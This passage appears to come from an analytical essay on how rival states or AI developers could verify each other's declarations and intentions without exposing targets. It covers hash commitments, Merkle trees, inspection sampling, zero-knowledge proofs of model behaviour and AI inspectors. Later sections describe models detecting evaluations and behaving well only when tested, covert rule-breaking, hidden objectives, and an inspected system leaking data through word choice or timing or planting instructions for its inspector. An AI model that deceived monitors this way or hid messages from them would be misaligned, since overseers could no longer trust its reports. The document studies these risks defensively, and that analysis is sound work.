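- Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same code, which takes about 2¹²⁸ tries.

A state can make a *cryptographic commitment* by running a statement through a hash function and publishing the resulting code. Others can't feasibly work out the statement from the code, so it stays secret until the state reveals it. Anyone can then hash the revealed statement and check that the codes match. The state can't substitute a different statement, because finding one that produces the same code is infeasible.

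Short or predictable statements need extra protection. In November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed on an unpublished Anthropic paper, posted a hash of its title so that he could later prove he had known it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts how Michael DeBono recovered the title with the help of two AI models, essentially by guessing every plausible title rather than by exploiting a flaw in the hash function. An entry such as "No site here" would be much easier to guess than a paper's title, so North Korea would add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Anyone testing a guess would then have to guess the random number too.

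### One sealed entry for every point on the map

With a single commitment to the whole list, North Korea would have to reveal everything or nothing. Philippe and colleagues instead use a *Merkle tree*, which combines many commitments into one code but lets the owner open each separately. North Korea would build it as follows:

1. Lay a grid over the map with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude. The grid is 420 points wide and 360 high, which makes 151,200 points, each roughly a mile from the next.
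2. Write each point's two grid numbers in binary, with nine digits each, and join them. Point (420, 360) becomes 110100100101101000. These 18 bits give the path to the point's place in the tree, with a left or right turn for each bit.
3. Put a sealed entry at every point, whether or not there is a site.
4. Join the codes of neighbouring entries in pairs and hash each pair. Repeat this with the resulting codes until, after 18 rounds, only one is left.
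5. Publish that last code, the *root*.

A tree with four entries, A, B, C and D, shows how North Korea would open one site. Hashing the codes of A and B together gives a left-hand code, hashing those of C and D gives a right-hand code, and hashing these two gives the root. To open D, North Korea reveals D and its random number, along with C's code and the left-hand code. Inspectors hash D with its random number, hash the result with C's code to get the right-hand code, and hash that with the left-hand code. If they get the published root, D was in the original declaration. C's code looks equally random whether or not C is a missile base, so seeing it doesn't tell inspectors which it is.

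In the full tree, North Korea would supply 18 such codes, totaling 576 bytes. It could also open an entry in stages. The outer layer gives the site's type, coordinates and status, and contains a commitment to an inner layer that lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium there. North Korea could withhold the inner layer until just before an inspection. The inner layer needs its own random number because the warhead count at a base is easy to guess.

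### How many sites inspectors need to see

Suppose North Korea declares 150 sites and 15 of the entries are false. Inspectors who open 20 at random miss all the false ones with a probability of

(135/150) × (134/149) × … × (116/131) ≈ 0.10,

so they have about a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one. The other 130 sites stay hidden. The table gives the chance of catching a false entry in other cases.

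| Entries opened, out of 150 | 1 false | 5 false | 15 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 30% | 66% |
| 20 | 13% | 52% | 90% |
| 40 | 27% | 79% | 99% |
| 75 | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore good at finding widespread cheating but likely to miss a single false entry. If one such entry could conceal enough chips to train a decisive AI system, inspectors would have to open most of the list.

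These figures assume that sites are chosen at random. Philippe and colleagues note that North Korea might prefer to set the order, beginning with sites that are already known or less sensitive. It could then leave any false entries until last. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests using public random number generators for a similar purpose. In its example, a state limits how many missiles it keeps in silos and periodically shows that certain silos are empty. Public random numbers determine which silos it must show, and satellites check those silos.

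Choosing map points at random would not work for North Korea, since almost all the points are empty. North Korea could instead seal a second, numbered list of the 150 sites, each with its place on the grid. Inspectors could then draw numbers from 1 to 150. This would reveal the total number of sites, which has its own risks (see "Proving how many without showing where").

### Finding sites that are not on the list

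Sampling tests whether the declaration is correct but not whether it is complete. If North Korea left out its 15 most important sites and described the others honestly, every inspection of a declared site would match the declaration.

Challenges are meant to fill this gap. If the United States suspects activity somewhere, it gives the coordinates, and North Korea has to open the entry for that point. Every point has an entry, so North Korea can't claim there is none to open. If the entry lists a site, inspectors visit it later. If the entry is empty, North Korea must allow a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is happening there. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of such an inspection gives North Korea a reason to declare everything at the start.

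That incentive depends on how good American intelligence is, because North Korea would risk little by omitting a site that the United States had no reason to suspect.

### What the challenges give away

Whenever North Korea confirms that a challenged point holds a site, it also confirms a target. Blind guesses pose little threat. With 150 sites among 151,200 points, a guess succeeds about once in 1,000 tries, and 100 guesses have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding any site. Challenges guided by satellite images are much more likely to succeed. If half the places that analysts suspect are real sites, ten challenges will confirm about five.

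The United States could even challenge only the places it was considering bombing. An empty entry would help it too, because the special inspection that followed would let it cross the place off its target list. North Korea could insist on a limit of a few challenges a year, but that would also make it safer to leave sites out of the declaration. North Korea could reduce the damage from each answer by adding an outermost layer that reveals only whether there is a site, without its type or exact position, though the attacker would still learn which square mile to study.

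To verify the declaration completely, inspectors must eventually open every entry. This is less dangerous if North Korea dismantles each site soon after inspectors see it, because the opened entries then never form a list of working sites. The declarations under the INF Treaty became harmless in the same way (see "What happened when rivals were asked to open their sites"). AI rivals that intend to keep their data centres and backups would not have this protection.

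However, they could stop before the end. The next table uses the earlier example of a rival with five copies of its weights among 100 possible sites. The attacker has 20 strikes that each work 90 per cent of the time, and the copies are assumed to stay where they are.

| Entries opened, out of 5 | Chance of catching one false entry | Attacker's chance of destroying all five copies if every entry is true |
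|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.012% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 40% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 60% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 80% | 11% |
| 5 | 100% | 99.95% |

Almost all the danger comes from revealing the last entry. If the two sides agree to open three or four entries at random and leave the rest sealed, the owner can't know in advance which ones will be opened, so falsifying any of them is a serious risk. The attacker is still far from certain of success. The arrangement fails if the attacker can find the remaining copy by other means.

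### When the contents can move

The scheme assumes a freeze, in which North Korea would promise not to move weapons between sites and satellites could watch for trucks. But an AI system's weights can travel through a cable in under half an hour, and satellites would not detect the transfer.

The owner can protect a backup that inspectors have seen by copying it to another site and erasing the original, so the address they learned is soon worthless. If the owner does this after every visit, the attacker never gets beyond the second row of the table.

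But moving a backup makes the declaration out of date. Inspectors who open another entry and find an empty drive can't tell whether the owner moved the backup or lied about it. For declarations that change, Philippe and colleagues suggest that the state make and sign a new commitment at regular intervals, with each signature also covering a hash of the previous signed commitment. The resulting chain ties the state to all its past declarations, so it can't secretly rewrite last month's declaration to fit what inspectors found today.

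An AI developer could publish a new root every morning. It would need to keep to a fixed schedule so that a rival couldn't infer from a new root that something had moved. It would also need fresh random numbers for every entry each time. If it reused the old ones, a rival could compare the codes supplied with entries opened on different days and might see which parts of the map had changed.

Even with frequent updates, an owner whose entry was false could send a copy of the weights to the site while the inspectors were still travelling. The slow encoding that lets an owner prove how many backups it has would prevent this if the owner had to answer questions about the encoded file as soon as the inspectors chose the entry. Challenges would still not expose a backup that the owner had left out of the declaration, because a drive in a safe gives analysts no reason to suspect its location.

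Chips suit the scheme better because they use electricity and take days or weeks to move. But for the same reason, a small computing site remains a target for longer after inspectors visit it. The owner of a large data centre could publish its address and seal only the details that satellites can't see, such as which hall holds the most valuable chips. Inspectors would then open a random sample of the sealed details.

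### Whether a rival could break the seal

A state can't take back a root once it has published it. A rival could save the root, along with the codes supplied with each opened entry, and attack them years later with better methods. That is a reasonable fear if the rival is an AI system good at mathematics, or a government that owns one.

AI systems made several advances in code-breaking in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. It also described a better attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher, shortened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. The full AES was not at risk. The AES result matters here because hash functions are built in much the same way. Aumasson's *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) describes the failure to find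 a stronger attack on AES as perhaps the more significant result.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks *structured lattices*, the mathematical basis of the main encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. The attack is far from practical. According to Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of those standards, though the group expects improvements soon. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that its advantage appears only in lattices far larger than any the standards use. NIST (2026), the American agency that issues the standards, remains confident in them.

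Two days later, American agencies issued a separate warning about encryption already in use. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems, but that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In accompanying guidance, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several cryptographic methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA did not say anyone had broken them. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the list of methods that 256-bit *elliptic curves*, which secure much of the internet, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought.

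SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) offers a similar interpretation and notes that RSA, an older method, still seems acceptable. Constantin's *Prince* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive was more pessimistic and included RSA among the methods at risk.

The parts of a sealed declaration rely on different methods, so the findings do not affect them all equally.

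| Part of the scheme | What protects it | Effect of the 2026 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed entries and the tree | Hash functions | No published attack |
| Signatures on each new declaration | Often elliptic curves | Forgery may be possible with 256-bit curves |
| Private delivery of opened entries | Often elliptic curves | A third party might decrypt recorded messages |
| Newer signatures and delivery methods | Often structured lattices | Theoretical attack, far from practical |

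The hash functions look sound. An executive at the security company Tenable, quoted in 南 (2026), *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试*, knew of no public evidence that AI speeds up a brute-force search against SHA-256, a common hash function. The executive estimated that a quantum computer making a trillion searches a second would need about 800 million times the age of the universe to find a file that matched a given code.

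A mathematical shortcut would make such brute-force estimates irrelevant. Governments also know things that the public does not. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery about current encryption was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. A state sealing addresses that will matter for ten years cannot be sure that its rival has no unpublished attack on hash functions.

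Philippe and colleagues propose two precautions. Each side could choose a hash function it trusts, and the two could be combined so that the result is secure as long as either one is. If doubts arose later, the state could make its commitments again with newer functions. This would help stop the state from altering its entries, but it would not improve secrecy, because the rival would still have the old codes.

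### Secrecy that does not depend on computing power

Some commitments would hide their contents even from a rival with unlimited computing power, because the published code fits every possible answer equally well. The cryptographer Torben Pedersen published a well-known example in 1991.

Let 1 mean "site" and 0 mean "no site". The state picks a secret random number r from 0 to 10, multiplies 2 to the power of its answer by 3 to the power of r, and divides the result by 23. It publishes the remainder as its code. If there is a site and r is 2, the code is 2¹ × 3² = 18. If there is no site and r is 9, the calculation gives 2⁰ × 3⁹ = 19,683, which also leaves a remainder of 18. For every code, exactly one value of r fits each answer, so a rival that tries all the possibilities still cannot tell which answer is true.

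The method's weakness is that a state can open the same code as "site" or "no site", whichever suits it, if it finds both values of r. Anyone can find them when the numbers are this small. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, finding both values requires solving a problem called the *discrete logarithm*, which cryptographers believe ordinary computers cannot solve in any reasonable time. Pedersen's method also works on elliptic curves, where the numbers are shorter. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, a declaration sealed on one of them would still be secret, but the rival could no longer trust that the state had not changed it.

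No commitment can be unbreakable both in keeping an entry secret and in preventing the state from changing it. If a code fits several answers, a state with enough computing power can find another way to open it, and if it fits only one, a rival with enough computing power can find that answer. For a list of targets, it makes sense to give secrecy the stronger guarantee, because an address may stay sensitive for a decade, while the state must be kept from changing an entry only until the entry is opened. If someone found a way to change entries a year later, it would be too late to alter what inspectors had already seen. A state could also publish two such commitments to each entry, based on different mathematics. It would then have to break both to cheat, and the rival would learn nothing from either.

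The escrow could keep its hash functions and use much longer random numbers. If each entry is hashed with a 512-bit random number to produce a 256-bit code, and the hash function scrambles its input as thoroughly as designers intend, about 2²⁵⁶ random numbers would produce the same code for each possible entry. Even a rival that could reverse the function couldn't tell from the code whether the entry described a base or an empty field.

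The rival might steal the list instead, as Israeli agents stole Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. Before a state can seal a complete declaration, it has to compile one, possibly for the first time, and a spy who copied that file would have every address. To reduce this risk, each region could build its own branch of the tree and send the capital only the code at the top of the branch, so that no single office held the whole list.

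## Showing intentions without showing targets

Good evidence that a rival is peaceful must be something a hostile rival couldn't produce, or could produce only by giving up much more than a peaceful one would. A promise of peace doesn't meet this standard, because an attacker would make the same promise. Even a complete and honest list of a rival's sites doesn't show whether the rival means to attack.

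Evidence about a rival's intentions can concern what it is doing now, what it is preparing to do, or what it wants. One kind can look harmless when another does not. A system might answer customers' questions all day while it maps another system's backups, and a system that has prepared nothing might still attack if it saw a chance. Present activity is the easiest to check because it happens on chips that people can measure, but it reveals the least about what the rival will do later.

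### Proving how a model behaves without revealing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For an AI model, the statement might be that the weights behind a published commitment produce a certain score on a certain test. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main parts of such a proof. The owner commits to the weights and rewrites the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers. Most of these calculations are sums with very many terms. A method called *sumcheck* reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms needs 30 rounds. In each round the checker sends a random number that the owner cannot predict, so an owner who has cheated will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer.

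*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that rivals could adapt, for example if B wants to show A that B's own model refuses to plan attacks.

1. A and B agree on the model's general design, which is public, and on a scoring rule, such as how strongly the model favours refusing certain requests. A states which scores would pass. B turns the design and the rule into a fixed set of equations.
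2. B sends A a commitment to the weights.
3. Only now does A choose the test requests and send them to B.
4. B runs the model on them, calculates the score, and commits to the score and to every intermediate result.
5. B proves, from the model's last layer back to its first, that each layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights.
6. A checks that these steps join into one chain. It accepts if they all hold and the score is in the agreed range.

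The order of steps 2 and 3 stops B from training the model to pass the particular test. A learns the score but not the weights. The proof is a file of roughly 20 megabytes, which B can send through a relay, so sending it need not reveal where the model is (see "Proving how many without showing where" for what response times can reveal).

The protocol uses a Pedersen commitment on an elliptic curve, so someone who broke the curve's security could forge a passing score but could not extract the weights from the commitment.

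Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. The table gives times on a single Nvidia A100 for text measured in *tokens*, the word fragments that models process.

| What the proof covers | Size of model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A score on 512 tokens chosen by the auditor | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | Just under 15 minutes |
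| One step of fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |

The first row comes from Liang and colleagues, who added up timings for the separate operations on artificial data instead of proving a whole run. The other two come from the survey by Xia and colleagues, who also cite a company, Attestable, that reports proofs for a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second. The time needed to prove a model's answers may therefore be falling quickly.

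Proving how a model was trained is much harder. Proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it, so 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks to prove on one chip. If the same ratio held for a training run on 100,000 chips, generating proofs as fast as the run proceeded would take 100 million chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an alternative from the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which both sides trust a neutral cluster to check the records of a run.

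Faster methods may give up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a model's whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a small sample of it. A full zero-knowledge proof for the same model took 388 seconds. But the sample includes some of the model's weights, so a rival could collect more and more of the model by requesting many samples.

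Even a perfect proof of this kind establishes only a narrow claim. Liang and colleagues warn against reading a certificate as a general guarantee of safety. A certificate also doesn't show which model is running, so B could prove that one model refuses to plan attacks while a different one plans them.

### Hardware that checks the work

Rivals could build hardware that checks claims about what their chips are running. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose putting a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip to record what the chip runs, sign statements about it, and perhaps block forbidden work. A military data centre could be cut off from outside networks and release only short statements of compliance.

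The rivals would have to trust these processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could make one of a pair, and the device would lock itself if their outputs differed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of devices. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, inspectors who examined one device in every 1,000 would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. That might deter someone who needed thousands of compromised chips, but it is less reassuring about theft, since a thief might need only one to extract a model.

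Some of the technology is already on sale. Nvidia's H100 can run programs in a sealed environment and attest to them. But *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the interfaces through which four vendors sell access to AI models and found that none offered customers this protection.

Inspectors could instead measure the chips from outside. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software learned the patterns of permitted work, here idling and running a small model, and raised an alarm at anything else. Although it was given no examples of training, it detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among the permitted work, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

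The weak point is the recording of permitted work, because the software's alarm threshold depended on 340 five-second samples from it. When Kimpson mixed 18 samples of training into them, the software stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson also didn't test the software against an operator who adjusted the disguise in response to it, as a government would.

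A sensor also has to be attached to the chip's cable, and whoever installs it learns where the chip is. That hardly matters at a campus that satellites can see. To keep a small site hidden, the owner would have to install a sealed sensor, and the rival would have to trust that the owner had attached it to the right machine.

### Chips outside the scheme

None of these methods shows what a rival is doing on other chips. Aarne and Petrie concede that checking selected sites "cannot speak to activities in non-flexHEG data centers". They suggest comparing every model a country has released with its verified training runs, since a model that matched none of them would expose a secret run. But the owner of a model built to attack a rival would never release it, so this comparison would miss it.

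Fitting the processors to nearly all AI chips would help with large projects. Aarne and Petrie still expect some people to obtain small amounts of unregistered compute, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only activity that uses thousands of chips for months. Both proposals leave this gap open partly because closing it would mean monitoring ordinary people's computers.

The gap is more serious for rivals worried about a first strike. The four servers in the earlier example would fall far below any such threshold, but a small hidden reserve like that is also a rival's best protection against being disarmed. Giving it up to make the proof complete would make the rival easier to attack, but as long as the rival kept it, it could never prove that nobody was using the reserve to plan an attack. Proofs about present activity are therefore most useful for large projects, such as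 a training run that would give one side a decisive lead.

### Choices that make a first strike harder

Preparations reveal more about a rival's intentions when they limit what it could do later. Suppose any rival would gain 3 points from being trusted, and a restriction on its forces would take 1 point from a peaceful rival but 5 from an attacker, because it would ruin the attacker's plans. Only the peaceful rival would accept the restriction, so accepting it is good evidence of peaceful intentions. If the attacker would lose only 2 points, both would accept, and acceptance would not help tell them apart.

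Scher and Thiergart discuss dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group but a very slow one to everything outside. Inspectors could check this restriction from the cabling. The outside connection could carry text to customers but not the data that a large training run has to exchange. The limit would also hamper an attack that needed thousands of chips to work closely together. It would do little against an attack that one group could carry out alone, since a few lines of text can be enough to order a missile launch.

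Other restrictions create a new danger. Aarne and Petrie consider giving each bloc the power to disable much of the other's AI compute, so that neither could race ahead without the other's consent. A government preparing a first strike could use that power to disarm its rival without having to locate the buildings that house the compute.

AI also makes preparations hard to interpret. A system that searches its own software for flaws is doing sensible maintenance, but if its rival uses the same software, it is also finding ways to attack. Vaynman and Volpe describe a similar problem with anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. Talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989.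 In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the necessary inspections might reveal too much about other American systems.

Vaynman and Volpe expected military AI to be at least as difficult, and suggested limiting what states do with such technologies instead of what they own. This could work for repeated, limited acts such as network intrusions, because the victim can deter the next one by responding to the first. They acknowledge that a violation would be discovered only after the damage. That is too late if the violation is a disarming first strike.

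A state could also train its weapons to refuse offensive orders and let others verify the training. Aarne and Petrie call this one of their most speculative ideas. They point out that it is unclear which strikes on enemy forces inside enemy territory would count as defensive. A system that followed this training might therefore still launch a first strike if it predicted that the other side was about to.

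### An inspector that reports only a verdict

The most ambitious proposal is to examine the rival's goals directly. An inspector would see everything, answer one question, such as whether a system plans to attack, and then be erased. This suits an AI inspector better than a human, who would remember the visit. Scher and Thiergart consider an AI evaluator of this kind, which both sides would trust with sensitive data and which would release only a harmless result.

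The nearest working example is a test of a commercial model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions held by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and by Singapore's AI safety institute. They used a sealed environment on an H100 in Google's cloud, so that the model's owner never saw the questions and the testers never saw the weights. Both sides checked a signed hash of the software running there, approved the code and sent in the weights and questions. Only overall scores came out, and then the environment shut down.

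The method adds less than 5 per cent to the computing required, far less than a zero-knowledge proof would. A rival could also send a copy of its model to a neutral building, so nobody would need to visit the sites where the model normally runs. But the testers used a fixed list of questions about harmful content. An inspector checking a model's goals would have to use judgement, and the model might be trying to deceive the inspector.

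### Why the inspector should pass on less than it learns

An inspector that learns a rival's plans will probably also learn its weaknesses. Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is planning an attack and, separately, a 30 per cent chance that B's reserve is exposed. If B attacks, A loses 20. If A attacks first, it prevents this loss, and it gains 2 if B's reserve is exposed but loses 10 to retaliation if the reserve is safe. A's expected result from attacking is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 10 = −6.4.

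If A knows nothing more, it loses 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average by waiting, so it attacks out of fear. With an inspection, the outcome depends on what the inspector reports.

| What A learns | When A attacks | Chance that A attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always | 100% |
| B's plans and whether its reserve is exposed | When B is planning an attack or its reserve is exposed | 58% |
| Only B's plans | When B is planning an attack | 40% |

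The full report removes A's fear of being attacked but gives it an opportunity to attack B. The shorter report prevents unnecessary attacks motivated by either fear or opportunity. B would also have less reason to plan an attack if it expected the inspector to find out.

Economists have studied human mediators who do something similar. In *Mediation and Peace* (2015), Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani prove, for a model of two disputing sides, that a mediator who can only make recommendations can be as effective at preventing war as an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement. The mediator hears from both sides in confidence and chooses its recommendations so that a strong side can't infer that its opponent is weak. The strong side then accepts terms it would reject if it knew of the weakness. Simple direct talks do worse because they lack this confidentiality.

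Both sides also have to believe the mediator. Andrew Kydd argues in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a mediator who cares only about avoiding war may not be credible, because it would say whatever kept the peace. An inspector program could avoid this problem if both sides had read its code and knew that it would report an attack plan even if the report started a war.

Revealing plans without revealing weaknesses is harder than the example suggests, because the two are probably related. A rival with an exposed reserve has more reason to strike first, for fear of losing it. So a verdict that B is planning an attack would also make A think that B's reserve was exposed.

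### What would make a verdict safe

Both sides would have to trust how the inspector was built. Trask and colleagues explain that their system's secrecy depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against its users. AMD, Intel and Nvidia, whose chips provide these environments, are all American companies, so the Chinese government might well expect collusion. The paired processors that Aarne and Petrie suggest could help. Anyone can also rebuild the ordinary software from its source code and check that the result matches what is running. An AI inspector is harder to check, because a matching hash proves that both sides have the same file of weights but can't rule out that someone trained a hidden loyalty into the model.

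The system under inspection must not be able to subvert the inspector. An inspector that questions the system has to read its answers, which could contain instructions or arguments designed to change the verdict. The inspector would be safer relying partly on measurements of the system's internal workings, but a capable system might have learned to disguise those workings.

The verdict must also carry no hidden message. A single yes or no conveys at most one *bit*, the amount of information in a coin toss, but repeated verdicts add up. There are about 75 million ways to place five backups among 100 sites, so a corrupt inspector could reveal the actual arrangement in 27 verdicts. With one verdict a day, A would have the full list in less than a month. Timing can leak even more, since an inspector free to reply at any second within an hour could convey almost 12 extra bits each time. The inspector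 should therefore reply rarely and at a fixed moment, and the two sides should agree beforehand what happens if it fails to reply, since silence can also be a signal.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed equipment to close such channels for a whole data centre, but have not built it. A device on the outgoing cables would release data on a fixed schedule and overwrite spare fields that could hold a message. Both sides would contribute to the random numbers it used, so neither could choose them. An optical splitter would give each side a copy of the traffic, so they could detect a compromised component without both having to trust the same processor.

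The design cannot stop an AI system from hiding information in its choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape even if someone re-ran the model to check its output. For a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. A written explanation of the verdict would help A, but at 0.1 bits per token, 1,000 tokens could hide about 100 bits, almost four times as many as the list of five sites requires.

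Finally, the model's goals must not change after the verdict. A verdict applies to one set of weights, and B could retrain the model soon afterwards. Scher and Thiergart suggest that attestation could show that the weights in use are the ones that passed, but this would work only on chips covered by the scheme. The same weights may also behave differently with new instructions or after reading new information. B could use Aarne and Petrie's hardware to bind itself not to change the system for a limited period, and the verdict would remain valid for about that long.

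### How well anyone can read a model's goals

Even if the box is perfectly secure, the inspector has to be able to recognise a hostile goal. An experiment at Anthropic gives some reason for optimism. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that score AI answers and to hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. An inspector that sees everything would have the kind of access the successful teams had. But the researchers had planted a single goal in a model that was not especially capable, and the teams knew there was something to find.

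Models can also behave well because they recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) describes training OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules. Its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the paper showed that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

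Those models are now old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from an expert panel led by Yoshua Bengio, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. The double-blind method keeps the questions secret so that a model can't learn the answers in advance, but the model can still detect that it is being inspected.

In the earlier example, A attacks if it thinks the chance that B is planning an attack is above 32 per cent, the point at which waiting and attacking have the same expected loss of 6.4. Suppose the inspector detects 90 per cent of hostile systems and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of peaceful ones. If B passes, the chance that it is hostile falls from 40 per cent to about 7 per cent, and A waits. If hostile systems recognise half of all inspections and behave well in those, the chance after a pass is about 28 per cent, just low enough for A to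 wait. If they recognise more than about 63 per cent, A attacks even after B passes.

An inspector could examine the AI systems that advise a government or control its weapons, but their weights don't contain the government's goals, and ministers could overrule or replace those systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends interviews and whistleblower protection, which are available now, but both might miss a plan to attack known only to a few loyal officials.

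### Would known intentions make targets irrelevant?

If A could be certain that B would never attack, it would hardly matter if B knew where A's backups were. Britain and France each have nuclear weapons that could devastate the other, yet neither plans its defences around that possibility. On this view, rivals need to hide their sites only because they are unsure of each other's goals, so research on how to read those goals would do more for peace than any number of decoys.

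The usual reply is that intentions change faster than arsenals. An election can replace a government in a day, and a developer can retrain a model in hours, while a large data centre stays where it is for years. If A reveals its sites because B has passed an inspection, A will still be exposed if B's goals later change. Repeating the inspection doesn't solve this, because B can refuse the next one and still know where the sites are.

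A stable goal can also lead to different plans as circumstances change. A system whose only goal is to survive may not intend to attack while an attack would probably fail. If it then learns where all its rival's backups are, attacking may become the safest way to survive, even though its goal hasn't changed since the inspector approved it. The inspector would therefore have to establish what B would do if it had the full list of targets. B has never been in that situation, and a hostile system has a strong incentive to lie about what it would do.

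The reply is weaker for AI systems than for governments. Nobody can freeze a government's intentions, but hardware might be able to hold a system's weights fixed for a month and provide proof that they hadn't changed. Two systems that could reliably read each other's goals and keep them from changing could safely reveal much more than any two states could. Until that is possible, inspecting a system's intentions is most useful for short-term decisions, such as whether to stand down during a crisis. A rival that accepts the inspector's findings but keeps its own backups hidden gets most of the reassurance and can still survive an attack if the inspector was wrong.
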